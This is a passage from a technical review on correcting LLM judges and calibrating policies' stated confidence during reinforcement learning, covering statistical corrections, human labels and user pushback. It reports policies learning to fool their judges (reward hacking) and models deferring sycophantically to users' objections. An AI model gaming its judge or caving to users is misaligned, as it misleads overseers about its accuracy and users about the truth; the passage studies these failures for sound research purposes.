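The last defense is to penalize the policy's distance from its starting model, as many versions of GRPO already do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains why this could work. In the 2022 experiments, true quality first rose with the square root of that distance, then declined. A strong enough penalty would stop the policy before the decline, but the judge's score does not show where the decline begins.

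The penalty has not reliably prevented cheating. Wong and colleagues used one in all their runs, and some still ended in cheating. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that adding one did not stop policies from exploiting judges that did not reason. The penalty can also hold back useful learning. Gupta and Joshi conclude that when the judge's errors are random, training with such a penalty can settle at a lower accuracy, and more training may not make up the loss.

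## Human labels used to correct a judge

A policy rewarded for matching a judge's verdicts learns to predict whether the judge will accept an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. People can help convert the first prediction into the second, without retraining the policy, by labeling a small set of answers that the judge has also scored. Comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts gives *s*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f*, the share of incorrect answers that it accepts.

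If the policy's true accuracy is *p*, the judge's pass rate is *a* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Suppose the judge passes 54% of the policy's answers, and we estimate from the labels that *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3. The true accuracy is then (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 40%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

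The formula can also correct stated confidence. If a policy has learned to predict this judge perfectly, the formula changes its stated confidences of 36%, 54% and 87% to 10%, 40% and 95%. This works only if *s* and *f* are the same at every level of confidence. The correction adjusts confidence but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

### How many labels it takes

Because the formula divides by *s* − *f*, it magnifies any error in the estimated rates. If people label *n*₁ right answers and *n*₀ wrong ones, and the judge gives *M* verdicts on the policy's answers, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

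[*a*(1 − *a*)/*M* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀]/(*s* − *f*)².

Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so *M* can be large enough to make the first term negligible. With 100 labels, half on right answers and half on wrong ones, the variance in the example is (0.000288 + 0.001512)/0.36, or 0.005. The standard error is the square root of 0.005, or 0.071, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 26% to 54%. With 1,000 labels, the interval runs from 36% to 44%. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which moves the 100-label interval to about 25% to 53%.

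People could instead label a random sample of the policy's answers and ignore the judge. In this example, that gives a narrower interval for the same number of labels.

| Human labels | Used to correct the judge | Used on the policy's answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% to 54% | 30% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 36% to 44% | 37% to 43% |

The judge reduces the need for human labels only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for this. In the most favorable case, where the policy is right half the time, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

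*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on questions with answer keys. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which gave 56 combinations of judge and policy. Using the judge would have saved human labels in only six of them, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These counts favor the judges because they leave out the extra work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

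A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. When a policy is usually right, a judge that accepts almost everything has high overall accuracy even though it catches few mistakes. The gap between *s* and *f* matters more. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, after the policy had learned to fool its judge, the judge accepted about 97% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones. With rates that close, even 1,000 labels would leave an interval from 0% to about 54%.

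Correcting the judge has an advantage over direct checks because a developer can reuse the labels on later batches of answers. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased when the share of right answers changes, as long as *s* and *f* do not. Some other corrections become biased when that share changes, such as adding the average gap between human labels and verdicts to the new pass rate. If half the labelled answers are right, the judge in the example passes 60% of them, so the adjustment is −10 points. Applying it to the policy with a 54% pass rate gives 44% instead of the correct 40%.

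Lee and colleagues tested their correction on six chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two replies was better, and users' votes served as the standard. The correction used a tenth of the votes as labels and removed most of the judge's bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Direct checks can also use the policy's own confidence, even when it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues divide answers into groups by stated confidence, sample at random within each group, and weight the results by group size. In simulations with 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when larger groups received more labels, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number. This design also helps measure calibration, because the labels in each group show directly how often answers with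 that confidence are right.

### Correcting individual scores

A developer who wants a better score for each answer needs more than an average. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) leaves the judge unchanged and trains a small regression model to predict the score a person would give. The judge writes a rationale and a score, and another model turns the rationale into a list of numbers. The regression then uses a weighted sum of those numbers and the judge's score to make its prediction. If the rationale adds nothing, the regression can give it no weight and return the judge's original score, so in principle it need not do worse than the judge.

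One version predicts a single number by minimizing squared error. Another returns a probability for each possible rating, and two more predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Sahoo and colleagues tested them with two judges on four datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize from Feedback | People's ratings of summaries, 1 to 7 | 8,590 | 6,310 |
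| HelpSteer2 | People's ratings of helpfulness, on five levels | 20,300 | 1,040 |
| Offset Bias | Pairs with a flaw planted in one answer | 6,800 | 1,700 |
| Nectar | GPT-4's rankings | 83,900 | 21,000 |

Only the first two datasets test agreement with people. The corrected judges consistently beat the originals, and training was about ten times faster than fine-tuning a judge. The journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), limits the claim of better performance to "optimized metrics", the measures each regression was trained to improve. A regression that predicts ratings more closely may therefore be no better at ranking answers.

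Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use far fewer labels. Their statistical model, Bridge, assumes that each answer has an underlying human preference score, *H*. The judge's underlying score is

*J* = *βH* + *γX*,

where *X* stands for features such as length or formatting. The number *β* stretches or compresses the human scale, and *γ* measures how much each feature moves the judge away from people. Nobody observes *H*, so Maia Polo and colleagues work backwards. They calculate *J* from the probabilities the judge gives to each possible rating, then fit the human ratings to *J* and *X*. For yes/no ratings with no features, the method reduces to the Platt fit that Agnihotri and Kapoor used before training.

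Bridge corrected the scores of six judges on BigGen Bench, where people rate answers on five levels, and on 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, the corrected scores consistently beat the raw ones on accuracy, calibration error and the probability they gave to people's actual ratings. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the raw scores. Bridge clearly beat the regression on BigGen Bench but only matched it on Chatbot Arena, so having some human labels at all accounts for much of the gain.

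Adding features showed where judges and people differ. All six judges rated long answers lower than people did. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave less credit than people did for creativity and more for bold text. These associations may not be causal, and the differences were not statistically significant on technical questions, where the sample was smaller. The differences still undermine the assumption that *s* and *f* are fixed, since a policy could change its judge's acceptance rates just by using more bold text.

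Corrections to individual scores also depend on the share of labelled answers that were right. Suppose half were, and *s* and *f* are again 0.9 and 0.3. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right, and a regression would learn to give each accepted answer a score of 0.75. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the score should be 0.36/0.54, or 0.67, so training it toward 0.75 would make it overconfident. If the labels are quality ratings, the corrected judge will also reproduce raters' tastes, including any dislike of hedging.

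### Passing doubtful cases on

A developer can also reserve human effort for the cases where the judge is unsure. Jung and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this with a statistical guarantee. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe it and try to strengthen it in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. The original method starts with pairs of answers for which people have already stated a preference. It sets a high confidence threshold, counts how often the judge's choices above that threshold differ from people's, and calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the developer's limit.

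The bound accounts for sampling error in the labelled cases. If the judge disagrees with people in 10 of 200 cases, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8%. The judge could therefore be used at that threshold if the limit were 10%, but not if it were 5%. Cases below the final threshold go to a stronger judge, and a person decides those that no judge can settle.

The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. The search for a threshold also depends on disagreement falling as the judge's confidence rises. Jin and colleagues found that this does not always hold, even with GPT-4 as the judge. To fix this, they query the judge repeatedly with different examples of human preferences, then train a small network on about 3,000 further examples per dataset to turn the judge's answers into a better confidence score.

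The tests of both methods used a limit of 15% disagreement, 500 labels and a chain of three judges. The guarantee was supposed to hold at least 90% of the time. The table shows the share of cases the judges settled and the share of 1,000 runs in which they agreed with people on at least 85% of those cases.

| Dataset | Jung and colleagues: settled | Runs on target | Jin and colleagues: settled | Runs on target |
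|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34% | 91% | 38% | 95% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52% | 90% | 56% | 93% |
| TL;DR summaries | 46% | 74% | 48% | 79% |
| HH-RLHF | 31% | 47% | 37% | 52% |

The new confidence score helped on all four datasets, but two still fell short of 90%. All four fell short when the chain began with a weaker judge. Chance variation in the test sets may explain some of the misses, but it is unlikely to explain a rate of 52%. Even where the method worked, the judges left 44% to 62% of cases for people. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 85% did much worse and never met the target on AlpacaEval or HH-RLHF.

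For factual questions, more evidence can settle some doubtful cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a method in which an unsure judge searches the web, reads the top three results and judges the answer again. If it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for human review, though the researchers did not carry out this review. They took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and used half to set the two confidence thresholds.

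The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the chosen limit in all 32 combinations of judge, policy and dataset. Web search greatly increased the number of verdicts. With a 20% limit, Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of its own answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without web search and 82% with it. Under a stricter 5% limit, no judge settled more than 21% of any dataset.

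The formal guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results use the best of many pairs of thresholds. Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that corrects for this search. In the main results, another language model classified each answer as matching the reference or not, so the error rates are relative to that model's classifications.

Even a valid guarantee of this kind does not make a judge safe as a source of confidence rewards, because it limits the judge's total error rate, not *f*. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer has an error rate of 10%, but its *f* is 100%. A policy rewarded for matching those verdicts would learn to state complete confidence.

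### When the people are wrong

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, although people disagree. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80 between annotators, on 1,994 items with three annotations each. For yes/no labels on a balanced set, two people would agree this much if each independently made mistakes about 5% of the time, but kappa can't detect mistakes that annotators share.

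In an October 2026 analysis, Choi and colleagues calculate how such errors change a judge's estimated rates. If people mark right answers as right at a rate *s*ₕ and wrong answers as right at a rate *f*ₕ, comparing the judge's verdicts with their labels measures the judge's agreement with those people. For the judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, and a labelled set in which half the answers are right, if people make independent errors on 10% of each kind of answer, the judge appears to accept 84% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones.

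The apparent gap between the rates shrinks from 0.60 to 0.48, so the formula corrects too much. The error is small for a pass rate of 54%, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 37.5% instead of 40%. But it converts a pass rate of 84% to an accuracy of 100% instead of 90%. If a developer used these rates to correct stated confidence, the policy's most confident answers would look certain.

More labels of the same quality would not help, but the error can be removed if *s*ₕ and *f*ₕ are known and the human and the judge make their mistakes independently. Let *x* be the share of all answers that are right and accepted by the judge, and *y* the share that are wrong and accepted. Then

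share accepted by both = *s*ₕ*x* + *f*ₕ*y*

share accepted by the judge only = (1 − *s*ₕ)*x* + (1 − *f*ₕ)*y*.

In the example, the two observed shares are 0.42 and 0.18, so *x* is 0.45 and *y* is 0.15. People marked half the answers as right, and the share is still half after the inversion formula corrects for their error rates. Dividing *x* and *y* by 0.5 gives the judge's true rates, 0.9 and 0.3.

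To estimate *s*ₕ and *f*ₕ, a developer needs answers whose correctness experts have checked more carefully. Choi and colleagues conclude that the true accuracy generally cannot be recovered if the annotators' error rates are unknown and each answer has only one label. They derive this correction but do not test it with human annotators.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, since a persuasive wrong answer may fool both a person and a judge. Suppose people accept every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and the judge also accepts all of those wrong answers. The judge then looks better than it is, with an apparent *f* of 22%, and the formula gives the policy's accuracy as 46% instead of 40%. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that the usual measures of agreement reveal little about whether people and judges find the same items difficult. A high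 agreement score therefore doesn't show that their errors are independent.

### Old labels and new answers

These corrections are hard to use in training mainly because people measure *s* and *f* on answers the policy has already written, and training changes what it writes next. The inversion formula still works if the number of wrong answers changes, but not if they become more or less convincing.

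In Zhou's experiment, using the judge's acceptance rates from before training would greatly overstate the policy's accuracy after training. Before training, the policy was right about 20% of the time. The judge passed 72% of its answers, including 65% of the wrong ones, so it must have accepted nearly all the right ones. After training, the policy was still right only about 20% of the time, but the judge accepted 97% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones, which implies a pass rate of about 92%. With the old rates, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.92 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 77%.

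Guarantees for escalation have the same weakness, because they assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, the error rate stayed below the limit even though many of the retrieved pages had changed. But the judge was assessing the same answers, and no policy was learning to exploit it.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, and combining the results. This would help if training only made answers longer, but not if it produced a new kind of wrong answer that nobody had labelled.

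The alternative is to keep labelling answers from the current policy. Detecting a large change takes fewer labels than estimating accuracy precisely. Fifty wrong answers are enough to estimate *f* to within about 13 percentage points, so a fresh sample of that size would have revealed the rise from 65% to 91% in Zhou's experiment. Wen and colleagues found that training on human verdicts can raise the annotators' error rates, so those need to be rechecked too.

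## Human corrections made during training

Labels collected before training go out of date as the policy changes, so a developer may need fresh ones during the run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a way to supply them on tasks with no answer key. An inexpensive judge scored every output, and a stronger language model, standing in for a human expert, commented on a small share of them. The researchers measured the quality of the outputs, not calibration.

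### Updating the judge while the policy trains

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on suggested topics and also served as the cheap judge, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment for each. Haiku was also the cheap judge, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The experts wrote a detailed critique of each output they read, then scored it from 0 to 100.

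The first version of the method corrects the judge by rewriting its prompt:

1. The expert critiques a sample of the policy's current outputs.
2. The expert model turns about ten critiques into a rubric for the judge. It repeats this 10 or 20 times, and the program keeps the three rubrics that bring the judge's scores closest to the expert's on 800 to 960 other outputs.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the judge's average score under those rubrics.
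4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If its average score has fallen by less than one standard deviation, training continues. Otherwise the process returns to the first step.

The second version fine-tunes the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. It starts with several thousand critiques of the untrained policy's outputs and adds new ones every 250 to 800 steps, whether or not the expert's score has fallen.

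For comparison, Ye and Benton trained the policies directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs and raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered.

| Setting | Change to the judge | Share of the gain | Expert samples, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
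| Qwen3-8B, stories | None | 8% | Only for checking progress |
| | New prompts | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuning, smaller budgets | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuning, largest budget | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5, research plans | None | 39% | Only for checking progress |
| | New prompts | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

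Rewriting the prompt helped Qwen3-8B, the weaker judge, but nearly all the benefit came from the first rewrite. Haiku did at least as well with its original prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better in both settings, but it needed more critiques. The smallest budget for Qwen3-8B started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round.

The written critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. A judge that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that also saw the scores, while a judge trained only on the scores was much less robust. Within 200 steps of each update, the score-only judge was rating the policy higher while the expert's ratings fell. But this judge also gave its score immediately, without writing a critique first, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the expert's comments from the value of having the judge reason before it scores.

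Another test helps show whether the labels need to be fresh. Ye and Benton saved the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B judge from each round and used each version to train a new policy from the start. Policies trained with the second- and third-round judges achieved the full gain, but the policy trained with the first-round judge, which was fine-tuned only on the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later judges were also trained on more examples, so freshness may not explain the whole difference.

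These results do not carry over directly to training a policy's stated confidence. Ye and Benton wanted the judge to rank each prompt's outputs in the same order as the expert, and they played down absolute scores in their instructions for writing rubrics. A judge that scored every output 20 points too high could still rank them correctly, but a policy rewarded for matching its confidence to those scores would become overconfident. It is also uncertain how well the savings would hold up with human experts, who disagree with one another and get tired, because the experiments used a model as the expert and had one or two runs per method.

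### Training on rewritten answers

Researchers used written comments to correct a policy's outputs before they used them to correct a judge. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called imitation learning from language feedback. A person reads a model's answer and describes its most important flaw. A language model then uses the comment to write several revised answers, a language model given a different prompt picks the best one, and the original model is trained to produce it.

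They tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, with up to 5,000 human comments. People preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained directly on human-written summaries. When a reward model also picked the best of 64 summaries, the rate rose to 50.8%. The selected revisions fixed the flaw named in the human comment 57% of the time, compared with 31% for revisions written without the comment.

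*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to short programming problems, keeping only revised programs that passed the tests. With just 122 human comments, the method raised the share of problems that a six-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt from 26% to 36%. Training on programs that people had repaired themselves gave 33%. When an OpenAI model from 2022 wrote the comments and revisions instead, the result was at most 25%, although today's models would probably do better.

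Neither study measured confidence. A comment such as "this date is a guess, so say so" could in principle correct hedging more precisely than a preference between two whole answers. But the revised answer would still be a fixed example that would go out of date as the model learns.

Detailed comments are also expensive. Chen and colleagues' annotators took an average of 27 minutes to comment on a program and repair it, at a cost of $23. At those rates, producing the 3,000 critiques that Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning run for Qwen3-8B started with would take 1,350 hours and cost $69,000.

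### Choosing what to correct

Because human time is expensive, developers want to spend it on the examples where a correction helps most. The best evidence that this can work comes from *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method corrects a reward model's training data before policy training begins.

GPT-4o first labels the better answer in each pair in a dataset. A reward model trained on these labels then scores all the answers. If it gives a much higher score to the answer GPT-4o preferred, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If it gives that answer a lower score, GPT-4o may have made a mistake. The program reverses the labels that disagree most with the reward model's scores and sends the next most doubtful ones to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated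 several times, and on the machine labels that seem most reliable, and repeats the cycle.

Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF data, the reward model was 89.6% accurate on unseen pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the TL;DR data, it was 88.0% accurate, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. They then used the reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained policies on the results. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to those of the model before preference training.

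| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The human labels came from existing datasets, so nobody corrected anything during the experiment. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, then reversed the 20% to 25% that didn't match its predictions, on the grounds that many were mistakes. This probably made the task easier, because a reward model could predict the resulting labels.

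The 6% figure is a share of the full dataset, but the method worked on only a random quarter of it, so people labelled about 24% of the pairs in that subset. GPT-4o had mislabelled about 25% of pairs, so in principle people provided almost enough labels to fix every mistake in the subset. Checking the same number of pairs at random would have found only about a quarter of those mistakes.

Choosing the right examples for humans to label was not enough by itself. In a test on HH-RLHF that started from the labels of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When Xu and colleagues left out two steps, repeating the human labels and discarding doubtful machine labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. So some of the advantage over random selection may come from how the method used the labels rather than which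 ones it collected.

When Ye and Benton rewrote the judge's prompt, neither of the two methods they tried for choosing examples made the judge agree with the expert more than random selection did. One method chose outputs whose scores varied most when the judge graded them ten times, and the other chose outputs on which the judge and the expert disagreed most. The results of two rubrics written from the same examples differed more than the average results of the selection methods did. But each rubric drew on only about ten examples, and Ye and Benton did not test selection with fine-tuning, where it might help more.

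*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selecting which answers to label while the policy was training. It used an online version of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers for a judge to label. The selection method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the answer pairs for which its implied preference was strongest. Across four models with up to seven billion parameters, this method had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, avoid occasional collapses in its general abilities. All the labels came from models, and the paper tested only one selection method.

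These findings are compatible because the methods had different aims. Xu and colleagues searched for wrong labels in a dataset where every pair was already labeled, so checking a correct label gained little. Ye and Benton, like Oh and colleagues, collected only new labels and looked for examples that would teach the judge or policy more than average. Targeting is therefore more promising for repairing a judge's existing verdicts than for deciding which new outputs to label.

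Targeted labels are also unsuitable for measuring calibration unless the analysis adjusts for how the developer chose them. If people mainly review the judge's likely mistakes, the judge will look less accurate than it is, and a correction based on those labels would lower the policy's confidence too far. A developer who targets corrections still needs a random sample to check the result.

### No direct test of corrected confidence

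A search of research preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that used ECE or the Brier score to measure how human or expert corrections changed a model's stated confidence. One search can miss relevant work, but none of the studies above measured the trained policy's stated confidence either. They measured preferences, test results or an expert's score.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study in purpose, though it used automated feedback instead of human corrections. Models played a game in which they answered questions, stated their confidence and received a score from a proper scoring rule. A summary of each model's past overconfidence or underconfidence then went into its prompt for new questions. Across four models and three benchmarks, this cut average ECE by 58% compared with the uncalibrated models and improved accuracy. Models can therefore use feedback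 about their confidence on some questions to adjust it on others. But the scoring required the correct answers, and the models' weights did not change, so the improvement depended on keeping the summary in the prompt.

### When a user pushes back

People also correct models in ordinary conversation by telling them an answer is wrong. Several studies have measured how a model's confidence changes after such an objection.

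In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models factual questions, then replied with a randomly chosen persuasive objection. The table shows the ECE of the models' stated confidence before and after the first objection.

| Model | TriviaQA: before | After | SciQ: before | After | Natural Questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
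| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Calibration worsened in eight of the nine cases. After the objection, Llama-3.1-8B often switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and its token probabilities were more overconfident than before.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared such changes with what the evidence justified. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it another model's choice and how often that model was right. They measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, which they adjusted so that its initial confidence was well calibrated, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how much the advice should have changed that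 confidence.

Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence in the original answer should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In the example, a change that large would leave the model 37% confident in its first answer, so it would switch to the answer less likely to be right. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence 1.1 times as far as it should have. Unless Gemma's initial confidence was above about 77%, it tended to switch even when the adviser was right only half the time and so provided no information.

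Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on Gemma, making its confidence about 21 points too high on average when it received no advice. It also made Gemma less likely to change its answer, although opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have had.

Frontier models differ greatly in how far they defer to users. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote prompts in which users expressed varying degrees of belief in 349 claims without giving any new evidence. Language-model judges estimated the degree of belief expressed in each prompt and each reply. The score is 100 times the slope between the two, measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference to the reply.

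Among leading models in August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A model with a score of 28 might raise its belief in a claim from 40% to 59% when the user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%. All the models deferred more when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, and Fable 5's score rose to 19. A low score doesn't show that a model is calibrated, because a model could ignore the user's opinion and still be confidently wrong.

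Changing confidence in response to a user is different from learning to be calibrated. A user's objection adds text to the conversation but doesn't change the model's weights. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that after an objection, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities on TriviaQA was 0.26 when the model was given the whole conversation. When it was given only the original question and its new answer, ECE was 0.08, close to its level before the objection. To test whether a model learns from a correction, researchers would need to train it on the correction, then measure its confidence on the same question and related ones in a new conversation.

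Users may also object to answers that are correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues chose their objections at random, so an objection was little evidence that an answer was wrong. Real users are sometimes right, and *PARROT* (2025) describes earlier work by Sicilia and colleagues in which going along with users sometimes improved calibration scores. But a developer who treated every objection as a label would train the model to defer to users even when they were wrong.

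Such training may affect calibration quite differently from an objection within a conversation. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) used GRPO to reward a model for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts. The model's ECE on ordinary MMLU questions rose by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance.
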